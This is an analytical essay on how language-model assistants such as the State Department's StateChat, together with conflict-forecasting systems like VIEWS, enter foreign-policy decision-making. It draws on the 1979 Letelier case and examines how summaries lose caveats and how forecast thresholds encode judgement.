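# AI and data analysis in foreign-policy decisions, and the visibility of human judgement

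## How foreign-policy decisions are made and where the tools enter

Foreign policy is a state's strategy towards the rest of the world, including which alliances it joins, what trade agreements it seeks and how it responds to an attack. Diplomacy carries out that strategy through representation, communication and negotiation. Bjola (2020) draws this distinction in *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* because discussions of AI often blur it. In most states a foreign ministry (in the United States, the State Department) does much of both. Its officials work largely by writing to one another, and software now does some of the reading and writing. Language models summarise reports and draft replies, statistical models estimate the chance of a crisis abroad, and screening systems sort visa applications. Researchers are also testing models that recommend what a state should do.

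It is easier to see what these tools change by first looking at a decision that officials took without them. Recalling an ambassador is a suitable example because the severity of the step can vary widely. Calling an envoy home for a few weeks of "consultations" is a mild rebuke, while leaving the post empty indefinitely comes close to breaking off relations.

### From a conversation to an archive

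On 21 September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador living in exile, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. US investigators traced the order to Manuel Contreras, head of the Chilean secret police, and the United States asked Chile to extradite him and two subordinates. Chile's Supreme Court rejected the request on 1 October 1979. The Carter administration had to decide how to respond, and the US government has since released much of the paperwork from that decision.

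Foreign-policy decisions are based on conversations. An embassy officer meets a judge, a general or an opposition politician and writes down what the person said. Several people work on even this first record. State Department archival notes on a conversation between Henry Kissinger and Chilean officials show that a desk officer drafted the record, a superior cleared it, and the desk officer, an ambassador and the interpreter agreed on the final wording.

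The embassy then sends what matters to the capital in a cable, a formal written report or instruction. The capital also sends cables to the embassy. One of these, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Chile*, passed on a letter from President Carter about nuclear non-proliferation. It was marked "Confidential" and "Immediate", was copied to several other posts, and ended with the name of the Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance.

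In the capital, a desk officer who follows a single country reads the incoming cables, intelligence reports and the press, and condenses them for people with no time to read the originals. The summary goes to the minister as either an information memorandum or an action memorandum. According to the State Department's *Correspondence Handbook* (2008), an action memorandum requires a decision, and there is a separate format for when the bureaus disagree and the recommendation is split. The minister approves or disapproves each item, or does neither. On one Chile paper, Kissinger approved the first two recommendations and left the boxes for the other options empty.

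In October 1979, a draft options paper for Vance listed nineteen possible sanctions, from removing the ambassador and the Peace Corps to cutting off private bank loans. Robert Pastor, the Latin America specialist on the White House's National Security Council staff, objected to the draft. In *Memorandum From Robert Pastor of the National Security Council Staff*, he asked on what grounds the United States could reject the Chilean ruling, by what right it could judge another country's courts, and what it hoped to achieve. He thought these questions should be answered before anyone chose a sanction, but "we seem to be doing the last, first." He also complained that the State Department had kept the case in channels closed to other agencies, which partly explained why he could not follow its reasoning.

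The decision eventually passed from the minister to the President. Vance sent the President a memorandum on 19 October, and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, conveyed the answer. Brzezinski (1979), in *Letelier/Moffitt Case and U.S. Policy to Chile*, listed the steps: a smaller embassy staff, a reduced military mission, no export-bank financing, and a public statement for White House approval by noon on 29 October. The department had already called the ambassador, George Landau, back for consultations straight after the ruling. Krause (1979), in *U.S. Recalls Envoy After Letelier Ruling*, reported from Santiago that this fell far short of what diplomats there expected. Some officials urged an indefinite withdrawal, but it did not happen.

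The last step is archiving. State Department rules require staff to file substantive documents in a central foreign-policy database, which the department's *Correspondence Handbook* (2007) calls the State Archiving System. Historians and courts work from the documents officials file there.

### Where software enters

Software can now enter this path at six points. The table sets each beside its counterpart in the Chile case.

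| Entry point | In the Chile case | What software can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Conversations, press and intelligence from Santiago | Sorted news, social media and satellite data |
| Summarising | The desk officer's digest of cables | Document categories, summaries, first drafts |
| Forecasting | An intelligence estimate of what would follow Pinochet's fall | A probability of unrest or conflict |
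| Screening | None; this belongs to visa work | Scores or flags on applications |
| Recommending | The paper with nineteen sanctions | A menu of options, sometimes ranked |
| Recording | Memos, margin notes, ticked boxes | Transcripts, logs, tracking of agreements |

Some uses of these tools are long established. *Data diplomacy*, by Al Fahim, describes a machine-learning tool that Indonesia's foreign ministry helped to build, which categorises diplomatic documents so that staff can summarise them in bulk. The State Department has its own chatbot, StateChat, and its rulebook, the *Foreign Affairs Manual*, has a volume on data and artificial intelligence. Many of the early uses look administrative, but *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, finds that governments and researchers are increasingly exploring language models for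 analysis, planning and decision support as well.

Most of the tools use one of two kinds of model. The first, a predictive model, uses past data to estimate a probability or score for a future event. Suppose analysts want early warning of instability. They can't measure instability directly, so they choose a measurable proxy, such as the number of deaths in political violence, and decide how many deaths in a month count as a crisis. They give the model years of monthly records from many countries, and it fits a rule linking earlier conditions to later crisis months. The model then estimates the probability of a crisis in a new month, and someone must set the threshold above which the system raises an alert. If the probability for a country is 0.3, the country goes on the watch list with a threshold of 0.2 but not with one of 0.5, even though conditions there are the same.

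The threshold is a statement about costs. If the probabilities are accurate, it pays to raise an alert whenever

p ≥ F / (F + M),

where p is the probability of a crisis, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed crisis. A ministry that considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose 0.2. The data can supply p. They cannot supply the ratio of M to F, which somebody has to choose.

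A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, first to predict what comes next and then to follow instructions. It takes in text and returns text, such as a summary, a translation, a draft cable, an answer or a recommendation. Its prose is equally fluent whether it keeps a source's caveat or drops it.

A "decision-support system" is software that informs, forecasts or recommends while a person formally decides. The term describes how the software is used, and either kind of model can serve in one. Bjola distinguishes four roles: an assistant that does one task on request, a critic that checks finished work, a second opinion that repeats the task for comparison, and a consultant that offers advice. He also separates structured decisions, which are repetitive and follow known rules (renewing a passport), from unstructured ones, which are new and have no clear set of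 alternatives (answering the Chilean court). In business-management experiments he cites, older rule-based systems could replace people in routine decisions but had limits in strategic ones. In a supporting role, they could help at every level, though only through the people who used them.

Bjola therefore expected AI to enter diplomacy mainly through structured work such as consular services, with international negotiations as the other likely area. He wrote in 2020, before language models came into general office use. These models accept a messy file of cables as readily as a form, so software can now be applied to a ministry's unstructured work more easily than he assumed, though that doesn't mean the output is good.

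Tools also differ in the kind of question they are used to answer. Bjola borrows a scale from the consultancy Gartner that runs from describing (what happened?) through diagnosing (why?) and predicting (what will happen?) to prescribing (what should we do?). Prescribing requires an aim, which no amount of description or prediction can supply, so Gartner's picture of a staircase, with each step adding value to the one below, is misleading at the top step. Pastor's third question was about this aim. Nineteen sanctions were under consideration, but nobody had settled whether their purpose was to force a trial, to register displeasure or to deter other governments from killing people in the United States.

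### Judgement and its traces

A person exercises judgement when they weigh incomplete evidence and conflicting aims to reach a decision that no rule settles. *AI-assisted diplomatic decision-making during crises* (Pokhriyal and Koebe, 2023) describes the need for judgement in crises, when information is scarce at first, some parties deliberately obscure it, and officials fall back on values and personal experience.

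The Chile file shows judgement most clearly where officials agreed on the facts. On the day of the court's ruling, four State Department officers filed a formal protest, *The Letelier/Moffitt Assassinations* (1979). They argued that Chile's military government could not turn to the communist world and depended on American goodwill. Pastor agreed that Chile's rulers had "nowhere to go, but us." The four officers concluded from this that Washington could safely withdraw its ambassador and press the Chilean military to drop General Augusto Pinochet, the country's ruler. Pastor used the same assessment to dismiss the Pentagon's fear of losing the region to the Soviets. But he still wanted a justification and an aim before any sanction, and a better forecast of Chilean behaviour would not have resolved that difference.

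An outsider can see this disagreement because the documents name their authors, state reasons, record dissent and carry a signature. The protest identified its signatories by their posts, and one of them had served as a political officer in Santiago before running the Chile desk, so a reader can tell what experience lay behind the argument. The officers set out their reasons point by point and used the Dissent Channel, which lets officials put disagreement with policy before the department's leaders. AFSA's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from the diplomats' professional association, dates the right to dissent to February 1971. Brzezinski's signature on the President's decision establishes who answers for the outcome.

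None of this makes the process transparent. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, had to sue to obtain the protest, forty years after the officers wrote it. Their names are redacted in the released copy, and the group learned three of them from Francis McNeil, one of the drafters. The head of policy planning politely acknowledged the four officers' protest and promised a formal reply, which researchers have not found. Government historians have also found no record of the 12 October meeting at which officials were to review the options. Most dissent takes place in ordinary memos, meetings and cables rather than in formal protests, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023).

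Official reasons can also differ from private ones. Brzezinski's memorandum justified the sanctions as a deterrent to terrorism. But Carter had written "I do not wish to break relations" in the margin of a report dated 2 October, before the options paper was finished. Rasmussen, in *President Carter, U.S.-Chilean relations, and the surrender of justice for Orlando Letelier*, takes the note as a sign that Carter's mind was largely made up. The old paper process thus hid a good deal, but where a choice survived in the file, a reader could usually trace it to a person and dispute the reason. Any fair test of software has to compare it with that imperfect record.

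### Why foreign policy is hard to compute

Pozniak and Sania argue that AI systems are hard to evaluate in this field for structural reasons, which they group into problems of representation, inference and specification. The Chile case illustrates each.

Representation concerns the moves available. The rules of a board game, even one as intricate as *Diplomacy*, fix what a player may do, but states can invent new proposals and legal instruments, and can negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. Pastor added a twentieth option to a seemingly complete list of nineteen in the same memo in which he criticised the list. He proposed an international panel of three jurists to assess the Chilean ruling, and David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, wrote "interesting idea" beside it. Ranking the nineteen sanctions would not have required a model to propose the panel, and a multiple-choice test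 could not have given credit for it.

The problem of inference is to work out what is true from noisy signals, some of them false. Chile claimed that its judiciary was independent, but CIA reports, secret for decades, indicated that Pinochet had personally intervened with the chief justice. Washington misled too, hinting before the ruling that it might withdraw Landau or restrict private loans, then doing neither. A model trained on public statements is therefore trained partly on bluffs. The record also doesn't show what would have happened if officials had chosen differently, so it contains no correct answer to check their decision against.

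Specification means saying what would count as success. Governments pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at the same time, and different offices defend different goals. The four dissenters wanted the murders to take priority, while the Defense Department's *U.S. Response to Supreme Court Decision in Chile* (1979) asked Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to write to Vance about the future of security relations. Brown's letter argued for keeping the military attachés in place, and Pastor called Brown's concerns "bureaucratically self-serving".

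Even in hindsight, there is no agreed way to judge the sanctions. Two assessments share most of the facts but differ over the policy's purpose. The Transnational Institute's January 1980 press report, *US Bluff in Letelier Case Bolsters Pinochet in Chile*, described the sanctions as little more than a slap on the wrist and noted that not one embassy official had yet left. Rasmussen grants that the measures were weak, since Chile had received no export-bank financing for five years anyway. But he defends the choice as rational because harsher steps would have used up Washington's remaining influence and might have hurt American business more than Chile.

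The argument is about what anyone can measure, and it doesn't follow that software has no place here or that people do better. Officials face the same unbounded options and missing counterfactuals, and the file from 1979 gives little sign that they handled either well. Pozniak and Sania, who found only a dozen relevant evaluations in a screen of nearly 80,000 papers, reject scoring a model on how good it is at foreign policy. They would test bounded tasks, such as whether a summary cites its evidence faithfully or a list of options includes non-escalatory ones, and return responsibility to an accountable person at each step. This approach is sensible but incomplete, because someone must still decide where one task ends and the next begins, and Pastor complained that his colleagues had divided the work in the wrong order.

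### Two expectations

People in the debate about these tools have two opposed expectations. The hopeful one is that the tools will give officials more time to exercise judgement. Al Fahim, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, points out that reading correspondence from missions around the world takes a lot of time and can overwhelm the reader. If software processes that correspondence, diplomats can concentrate on persuasion and on people, where she thinks humans keep their advantage. In Bjola's optimistic scenario, the tools also help officials react faster, reduce gaps in information and check cognitive bias.

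On the other view, the tools displace human judgement and make the displacement hard to see. Bjola's pessimists imagine ministries that trust a machine's suggestions over those of their own diplomats abroad, and people who grow afraid to choose for themselves. He ties this to AI much stronger than any that existed when he wrote, but a milder version can happen with simpler tools. When a model reduces forty cables to one page, it determines which facts the minister will weigh. Theorists of hidden agency add that a score or a summary can make such a choice look like a plain fact about the world.

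Both views could describe the same options memo with a minister's signature at the bottom. They differ over whether, before the minister signed, anyone had read the cables behind the summary, added an option that the software had not offered, or could defend the choice without appealing to the output. Pozniak and Sania propose comparing people alone, models alone and the two together on the same task, which would at least show how far officials come to rely on the models.

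## Language-model assistants and the diplomatic report

*Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*, an investment record from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, reports that State Department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, on top of media summaries and structured reports from more than 270 posts. In the Chile case, desk officers condensed cables and reports like these for the minister. Some foreign ministries now give part of that work to an assistant, a program that lets officials question a language model and get a summary or a draft.

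### From a question to an answer

A language model on its own can draw only on its training text, which does not include last week's cables. Assistants that work from a ministry's files therefore usually rely on retrieval, in which software finds passages that seem relevant and passes them to the model with the question. If an officer asks whether a neighbouring government will survive the winter, information can be lost or distorted at each of the five steps between the files and the answer.

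The software first splits every document into passages, because short pieces are easier to match to a question. An engineer chooses the passage length, often a few hundred words. If a diplomat warns in the second paragraph of a cable that a contact may be unreliable, and reports the contact's claim in the seventh, the warning and the claim can end up in different passages.

It then indexes the passages. A separate model turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. The vectors represent a passage's subject well but miss much of its other meaning. "The cabinet will split" and "we doubt the cabinet will split" can have similar vectors, and mentioning a contact's bad record may barely change a passage's vector.

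For retrieval, the software converts the question into a vector q and compares it with the vector d of each passage:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

The retrieval system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, and an engineer also chooses k. If k is 8 and twelve passages bear on the question, at least four never reach the model. The missing passages may include a sceptical cable that uses different words from the question. Five cables repeating the same rumour can fill five of the eight places and look like five independent sources.

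The model now writes the summary. Besides the question and the passages, it receives standing instructions that the officer did not write. In FedScoop's *Mobile app, cable queries among planned expansions of State Department's AI chatbot* (2025), John Silson, an analytics director at the State Department, described how such instructions might tell the model that it is a mid-career professional at the department and should produce a summary in a given format. If the format has no place for the reliability of sources, the summary may well omit it. The model may also invent a missing date, connect two events with a cause that neither passage mentions, or fill a gap from its training text as though the material came from the files.

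Finally, the officer edits the draft. Comparing it with the retrieved passages will expose many invented claims. Omissions are harder to catch, because nothing in the draft marks them and the officer would have to search the files independently. The officer may also cut a caveat that the assistant kept, to save space. Unless the ministry keeps the question and the passages, later readers will have only the edited text.

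The risk depends on what is in the files. FAMsearch, a State Department tool, uses the department's 30,000-page rulebook to answer questions. A rulebook normally has one current rule on a point, and an officer can open it to check the answer. Cables, by contrast, contradict one another, go out of date and rest on sources of very uneven quality.

### How a rumour becomes a forecast

An assistant can distort a report without making up an event. In a hypothetical case, an embassy officer writes, "A junior official in the transport ministry, who has twice been wrong about cabinet matters, thinks the cabinet may split over the budget. We have no second source." An assistant condenses the day's cables, and this becomes "A government official reports that the cabinet may split over the budget." At the end of the week it summarises the daily summaries, and the line becomes "The cabinet is likely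 to split over the budget."

The first round removed the details of provenance, including any mention of the contact's record and the lack of a second source. The second removed all mention of the contact and changed "may" to "likely". A reviewer who checked only names, dates and events would have approved both versions.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose cabinets like this one split in 5 per cent of quarters. The contact predicts 40 per cent of the real splits, but he also predicts one in 20 per cent of the quarters when nothing happens. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a split after his report is

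(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.10.

If the contact is instead well placed, predicts 80 per cent of real splits and gives a false alarm in only 4 per cent of quiet quarters, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.51. Both contacts used the words "may split", so the reader needs the description of the source to tell a one-in-ten chance from an even one. A ministry with an alert threshold of 0.2 would not act on the original cable, but the word "likely" in the weekly summary would put the country on its watch list.

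### StateChat in use

The State Department's StateChat is the best-documented assistant in any foreign ministry. Staff had begun experimenting with public chatbots in 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*. The Technology Modernization Fund began its $18.2 million investment in May 2024, and the department built the tool with technology from Palantir and Microsoft. The State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) describes a very limited prototype that gave each user one conversation and deleted it after 24 hours. Uploaded documents took hours to process, and the prototype had no link to internal files.

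About 150 people tested that version, and 8,000 had joined by the end of a five-month beta phase. The department launched the tool for general use in late 2024. The number of users rose from 12,000 to 23,000 during its first full quarter and passed 62,000 by June 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*. The 98 per cent adoption mentioned in official accounts is the share of diplomatic posts where somebody uses StateChat. The fund puts the department's workforce at 80,000, so 62,000 users would be about 78 per cent of the staff.

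Staff use StateChat to draft, summarise, translate and look up rules. Some offices have built their own versions, including one for writing job descriptions. In March 2025 the department was still working on cable search, which Silson hoped would let staff ask when the department last met someone or what officials had said around the world. StateChat later received a security authorisation to draw on cables, shared files and internal reports if they are unclassified. The telegram with Carter's letter was classified "Confidential", so StateChat could not use a modern equivalent. On the most delicate subjects it therefore answers from incomplete records.

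Individual officers have used AI for tasks beyond the official list. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes one who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, synthesise cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, completing several days' work in an afternoon. Kruchoski, a former State Department official who now works for a consultancy, writes in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2026) that the tools he describes "are not for high-stakes use", but drafting strategic recommendations from cables comes close to such use.

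The department has also applied StateChat to its own personnel system. In June 2025 it told staff that the chatbot would help choose members of the Foreign Service Selection Boards, the panels that decide on promotions each year, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job* (2025). The panel members would still judge the candidates, but a panel's composition can affect who is promoted, so this use is more consequential than drafting or translation.

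### The playbook and the plans for agents

The department released its playbook in July 2026 as a guide for other agencies. The playbook divides a project into seven stages, from two or three years of groundwork to a final impact assessment of six to eight weeks. Before launch, specialists independent of the developers tested StateChat for security, reliability and accuracy in context, among other qualities. The department surveyed users about the tool's benefits only after a year of general use, when tens of thousands of people already had it. That order is better suited to finding out whether people like a product than whether their summaries have become worse.

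The next step is agents, AI systems that carry out several steps of a task without a fresh instruction for each. In February 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, said "We're going to roll out agentic AI" (FedScoop, *State Department is gearing up to 'roll out agentic AI'*). The department's 2025 inventory of AI uses did not explicitly list any such tools. Two months after Fletcher's statement, her colleague Amy Ritualo said the department was at "an exploration stage" (FedScoop, *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on 'high-volume workflows'*, 2026). Her main example of a use for agents was the paperwork for diplomats moving between posts with their families and pets. She ruled out letting agents make foreign-policy decisions but said they might stress-test a policy.

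The playbook gives the example of a diplomat writing a cable on visa policy. Without being asked, one agent points out relevant guidance, another checks related cables and a third suggests formatting. IBTimes UK described this as agents that could soon draft cables without prompting, but in the example the diplomat is still the author. Even so, the agent's selection of related cables would shape what the diplomat considers, and the diplomat would not have chosen the search terms.

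### Do the savings add up?

The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* makes three claims about time saved. The table converts them to the same units, assuming 52 working weeks a year.

| Claim | Hours a week | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours a week per user, if it held for all 62,000 users | 124,000 | 6.4 million |
| 20,000 hours a week "across top use cases" | 20,000 | 1.0 million |
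| Nearly 2 million hours in 2026 | about 38,000 | 2.0 million |

The highest figure is more than six times the lowest. The figures could be consistent if the two hours apply only to regular users. Some 10,000 people saving two hours each would account for the 20,000 hours, and about 19,000 would account for the annual total. The words "top use cases" may explain part of the remaining gap. But the fund does not show how it got from one number to another.

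In March 2025, when StateChat averaged about 10,000 users a week, Silson claimed savings of 20,000 to 30,000 hours a week. It is also odd that the fund still gives 20,000 after a large expansion. Perhaps later users save less time, or perhaps nobody has recalculated the estimate.

The fund values its projected time saving for 2026 at $94 million, or about $47 an hour. Kruchoski puts the full cost of an overseas Foreign Service position at more than $350 an hour, so the value depends heavily on whose time the tool saves. It also depends on what people do with that time. The fund says teams now spend more of it on analysis and building relationships, but gives no measurement of either.

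At least some of these claims are based on a survey that the department ran in August and September 2025. Smith reports that 3,700 employees started it and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyse. Among regular users, 90 per cent reported saving time, and the average saving was 1.6 hours a week *per task*, not per user. Employees chose whether to take part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented, and the department warned that the results do not support statistical inference. The fund repeats the survey's finding that 96 per cent of users would recommend the tool but omits this warning, and there is no sign that a language model caused the omission.

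The savings may still be real. Kruchoski cites a St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank study in which AI users reported saving 5.4 per cent of their time. That is just over two hours in a 40-hour week, close to the fund's figure, though these users also estimated their own savings.

Regular users who saved no time blamed poor answers, weak links to other systems and the time they spent checking. Some found that checking took longer than doing the task by hand. This is a particular problem for summaries, because most of the time saved comes from not reading the originals, and a full check means reading them. Careful officers will therefore tend to report smaller savings than careless ones, who will look like successes in a survey of hours saved. The department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a page sponsored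 by technology vendors. Training can help officers decide which summaries to check, but a full check will still take time.

### A minister's own assistant

Singapore's best-known diplomatic assistant belongs to the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, a retired eye surgeon. He described it to a conference of software engineers in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026), about three months after he started running it. According to his published technical notes, *NanoClaw*, the assistant runs on a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer, and uses Anthropic's Claude as its language model. It connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp, handles voice and images, and runs recurring tasks on a schedule.

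The minister combined the existing NanoClaw, by the programmer Gavriel Cohen, which connects Claude to the messaging services, with a method from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The method turns notes, papers and PDFs into an interlinked personal encyclopedia, as The Independent Singapore's *'Singapore's AI obsession just hit Everest'* explains. Balakrishnan told the conference that he was visiting 12 countries that month and would meet hundreds of people. Business Today's *This Foreign Minister earns more than many Indian CXOs* quotes him as finding language models useful for analysis, drafting briefs and speeches, and answering questions, including parliamentary ones.

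Plain retrieval software returns to the original passage for each question, but in an encyclopedia of this kind a model has already condensed the sources into notes, which later answers may draw on. If the notes leave out a caveat, such as a contact's poor record, every later answer that relies on them can leave it out too. The risk is smaller when the sources are the minister's own speeches and transcripts, which make up much of this collection, because he knows what he said and meant.

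He has also warned against applying language models to every problem and insists that users cannot outsource understanding or accountability, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore's Foreign Affairs Minister warns against depending on AI*. He built his own tool and chose NanoClaw partly because its code was short enough to understand, so he is better placed to follow that advice than a minister who receives a finished brief. The Mint column on the project raised a different concern, that the tool could do the work from which junior diplomats learn.

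Vietnam's foreign ministry is at an earlier stage. Its deputy minister, Le Anh Tuan, told reporters in July 2026 that the ministry had moved from researching AI to piloting it for preparing reports and processing information. It was still exploring wider use in search, translation and classification, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam's foreign ministry sets sights on digital ministry, diplomats* (2026). He also said that humans would make the final decisions on matters of political, legal or strategic weight. That leaves open how much of the material they read will have been selected by a model.

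| Country | In use | On trial | Planned or under study |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | StateChat for drafting, summaries, translation and rule searches | Staff-built tools in test environments | Agents that assist with cables and staff moves |
| Singapore | The foreign minister's personal assistant | | Agents across the public sector |
| Vietnam | | Report preparation and information processing | Wider search, translation and classification |

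### How often summaries lose caveats

No ministry in the table has published an error rate for summaries of its own cables. The closest measurements come from science and journalism. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported. For instance, a finding that a treatment *was* effective in one group of patients might become a claim that it *is* effective. Changing "may" to "likely" is the same kind of error.

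Most of the models broadened the findings even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The researchers also compared model summaries with human-written ones and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models. Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If people overgeneralised in 20 per cent of summaries (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that the models did so in about 55 per cent, less than three times as often.

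A second study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), came closer to testing the whole process of search and summary. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers that four commercial assistants gave to news questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. In 31 per cent, the sourcing was seriously flawed, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions.

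These rates don't transfer directly to a foreign ministry. The news assistants searched the open web, while StateChat can search a controlled collection. Scientific caveats mostly concern how broadly a finding applies, but caveats in cables often concern a person's reliability and motives, and models could be better or worse at preserving those. Both studies also tested models that developers have since replaced. This matters less if a ministry uses an older model. Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* describes a switch from Claude to GPT-4.1, which was released in 2025.

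Peters and Chin-Yee also measured only one round of summary, while ministries often use several. If each round loses a given caveat with probability r, independently of the other rounds, the caveat survives n rounds with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At the study's lowest rate for those three models, 26 per cent, it would survive two rounds 55 per cent of the time, and at the highest, 73 per cent, only 7 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has shown that the rates apply to cables or that the losses are independent. Still, it seems worth testing a ministry's whole chain of summaries instead of a single summary.

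### People lose caveats too

Defenders of these tools can reply that desk officers have always dropped caveats, and that no one can read 6,300 cables a day. The first point is right, since qualifications are easy to cut from a digest. The comparison by Peters and Chin-Yee suggests that models are worse than people at keeping them, but it concerned science summaries. A tired desk officer at the end of a crisis may do worse than the people in that comparison.

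The volume argument is weaker than it sounds, because dividing the cables by country makes the reading manageable. At ten minutes each, a day's 6,300 cables would take 1,050 hours to read. Divided evenly among 270 posts, they come to about 23 cables per post, or just under four hours of reading. That is still a heavy load for a country desk, and real traffic is uneven.

An officer who has followed one country for years may remember that a contact in the transport ministry was wrong twice before. A colleague can ask that officer why a line in the digest seems so confident. Officers differ in what they leave out, so one may notice what another missed. But when posts use the same assistant, a single standing instruction can cause the same omission in every summary.

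The software has an advantage on questions that cut across desks. If a minister wants to know what officials have told forty governments about a sanctions proposal, no desk officer has the whole file, and the realistic alternative may be a few phone calls. Even an imperfect search of the cables could be a large improvement. The State Department has also used AI to review old cables for declassification. Its *State AI Pilot Results June 24 2024* (2024) reports that this cut the volume left for people to review by 80 per cent.

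A ministry can also reduce the losses while still using the assistant. Engineers can attach the description of a source to every passage that contains its claims. Weekly summaries can draw on the original cables instead of the daily summaries, and the assistant can display the passages behind each line. To test these changes, a ministry could plant caveats in a set of practice cables and count how many reach the final page, first with desk officers alone and then with the assistant. The trial would cost little compared with $18.2 million, and it would measure the loss of caveats, which a survey of hours saved cannot.

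## Models that forecast crises and votes

In the hypothetical case of the unreliable contact, the minister read that a cabinet was "likely" to split. A forecasting model gives a number instead, such as a 0.3 probability of a crisis next month. People make choices at every step in producing that number, even though it looks more objective than the word "likely".

### From news reports to a warning

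Most conflict models start from event data, which are records of who did what to whom, when and where. Human coders or software extract these records from news reports and similar accounts. The widely used Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts deaths in organised violence and gives a "best" estimate for each event. People have to choose the news sources, define an event and settle conflicting death tolls. If no reporter works in a region, killings there may never enter the data, and the region will look peaceful. Participants at a 2025 meeting in Berlin noted that conflict datasets often miss small or informal armed groups, according to the Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025). Mobile-phone data, a newer source, over-represent wealthy subscribers, according to research cited by Pokhriyal and Koebe.

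The modellers then define the outcome to predict, which is a proxy for what a ministry wants to know. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) asked 13 teams to predict monthly deaths in "state-based" conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts massacres of civilians and fighting between militias separately, so those deaths would not be in the total. A bloodless coup or a cabinet split would also add nothing to it. An accurate forecast of these deaths could therefore miss the political instability that a ministry wants to be warned about.

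Forecasters also choose what area each forecast covers. Some teams use whole countries and others use square cells about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. A cell that straddles a border is assigned to the country with the larger share of it, along with any deaths in the rest of the cell.

Next, the modellers fit a rule to past cases. The organisers supplied about 100 variables at each level, covering 1990 to 2017, and each team chose its own type of model. Two entries used little more than each country's recent death counts. They are easy to explain, but one cannot predict the outbreak of a new conflict and the other cannot predict any change in trend. More complex models can do both in principle. In an earlier competition on *changes* in deaths, however, most entries scored worse than a "no-change" forecast, which assumed that the number of deaths in each country would stay the same. This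 forecast is hard to beat because 87 per cent of country-months have no deaths, but it cannot warn of a change.

A forecast that gives only the mean number of deaths can hide a serious risk. A 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 per cent chance of two deaths both give a mean of 1.2, but only the first should worry a foreign ministry. The challenge therefore called for a full range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, which Hegre and colleagues describe as new to the field.

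Finally, someone sets the threshold that turns a forecast into a warning. Many forecasts are published without one, so users have to set it themselves. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO)'s *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026) notes that people find conflict forecasts hard to put in context without a threshold or baseline. The institute is discussing automatic alerts with the United Nations humanitarian office.

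### Three systems and their records

The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) was an early American attempt at large-scale crisis forecasting. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding it in 2007. Its software coded news stories as events, which statistical models then used to forecast rebellions, international crises and other upheavals. In 2023, a successor called POLECAT replaced the public ICEWS event data.

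PREVIEW is the German Foreign Office's data tool for crisis early warning. PeaceLab's *Crisis Early Warning* (2021) credited it with raising awareness of the possibilities and limits of conflict prediction. The ministry also co-hosted the Berlin meeting in September 2025, which included seminars on forecast modelling. It appears not to have published scores for PREVIEW's forecasts, so outsiders cannot judge the tool's accuracy.

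VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, is much more open, since anyone can download its forecasts and code. PRIO and Uppsala University run it. The project began in 2017 and has published monthly forecasts since June 2018, according to a project record at NAISS, Sweden's academic computing infrastructure. The OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI) describes a version trained on 535 million data points and more than 250 variables.

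PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. Because wars tend to last, a list copied from the previous year would also get many countries right, and the announcement doesn't compare the forecasts with such a list.

The system's forecasts for 2026 are cautious. The central estimate for Ukraine was 28,300 battle deaths, compared with the 59,600 UCDP had already recorded for 2025 when the forecast came out. For Sudan it was 4,300, compared with about 7,200 recorded so far that year, even though the estimate had more than doubled in a month. This is partly because the figures are means rather than the most likely death tolls. If a war has an even chance of continuing at 60,000 deaths a year or ending at once, the mean is 30,000, although neither outcome would produce that number.

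VIEWS can also spread risk too widely on the map. For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, it predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells, but only seven cells reached that level. A competing model, ShapeFinder, predicted eight such cells. This comparison comes from *The geometry of conflict* (2026), the paper that presents ShapeFinder, so it may favour that model.

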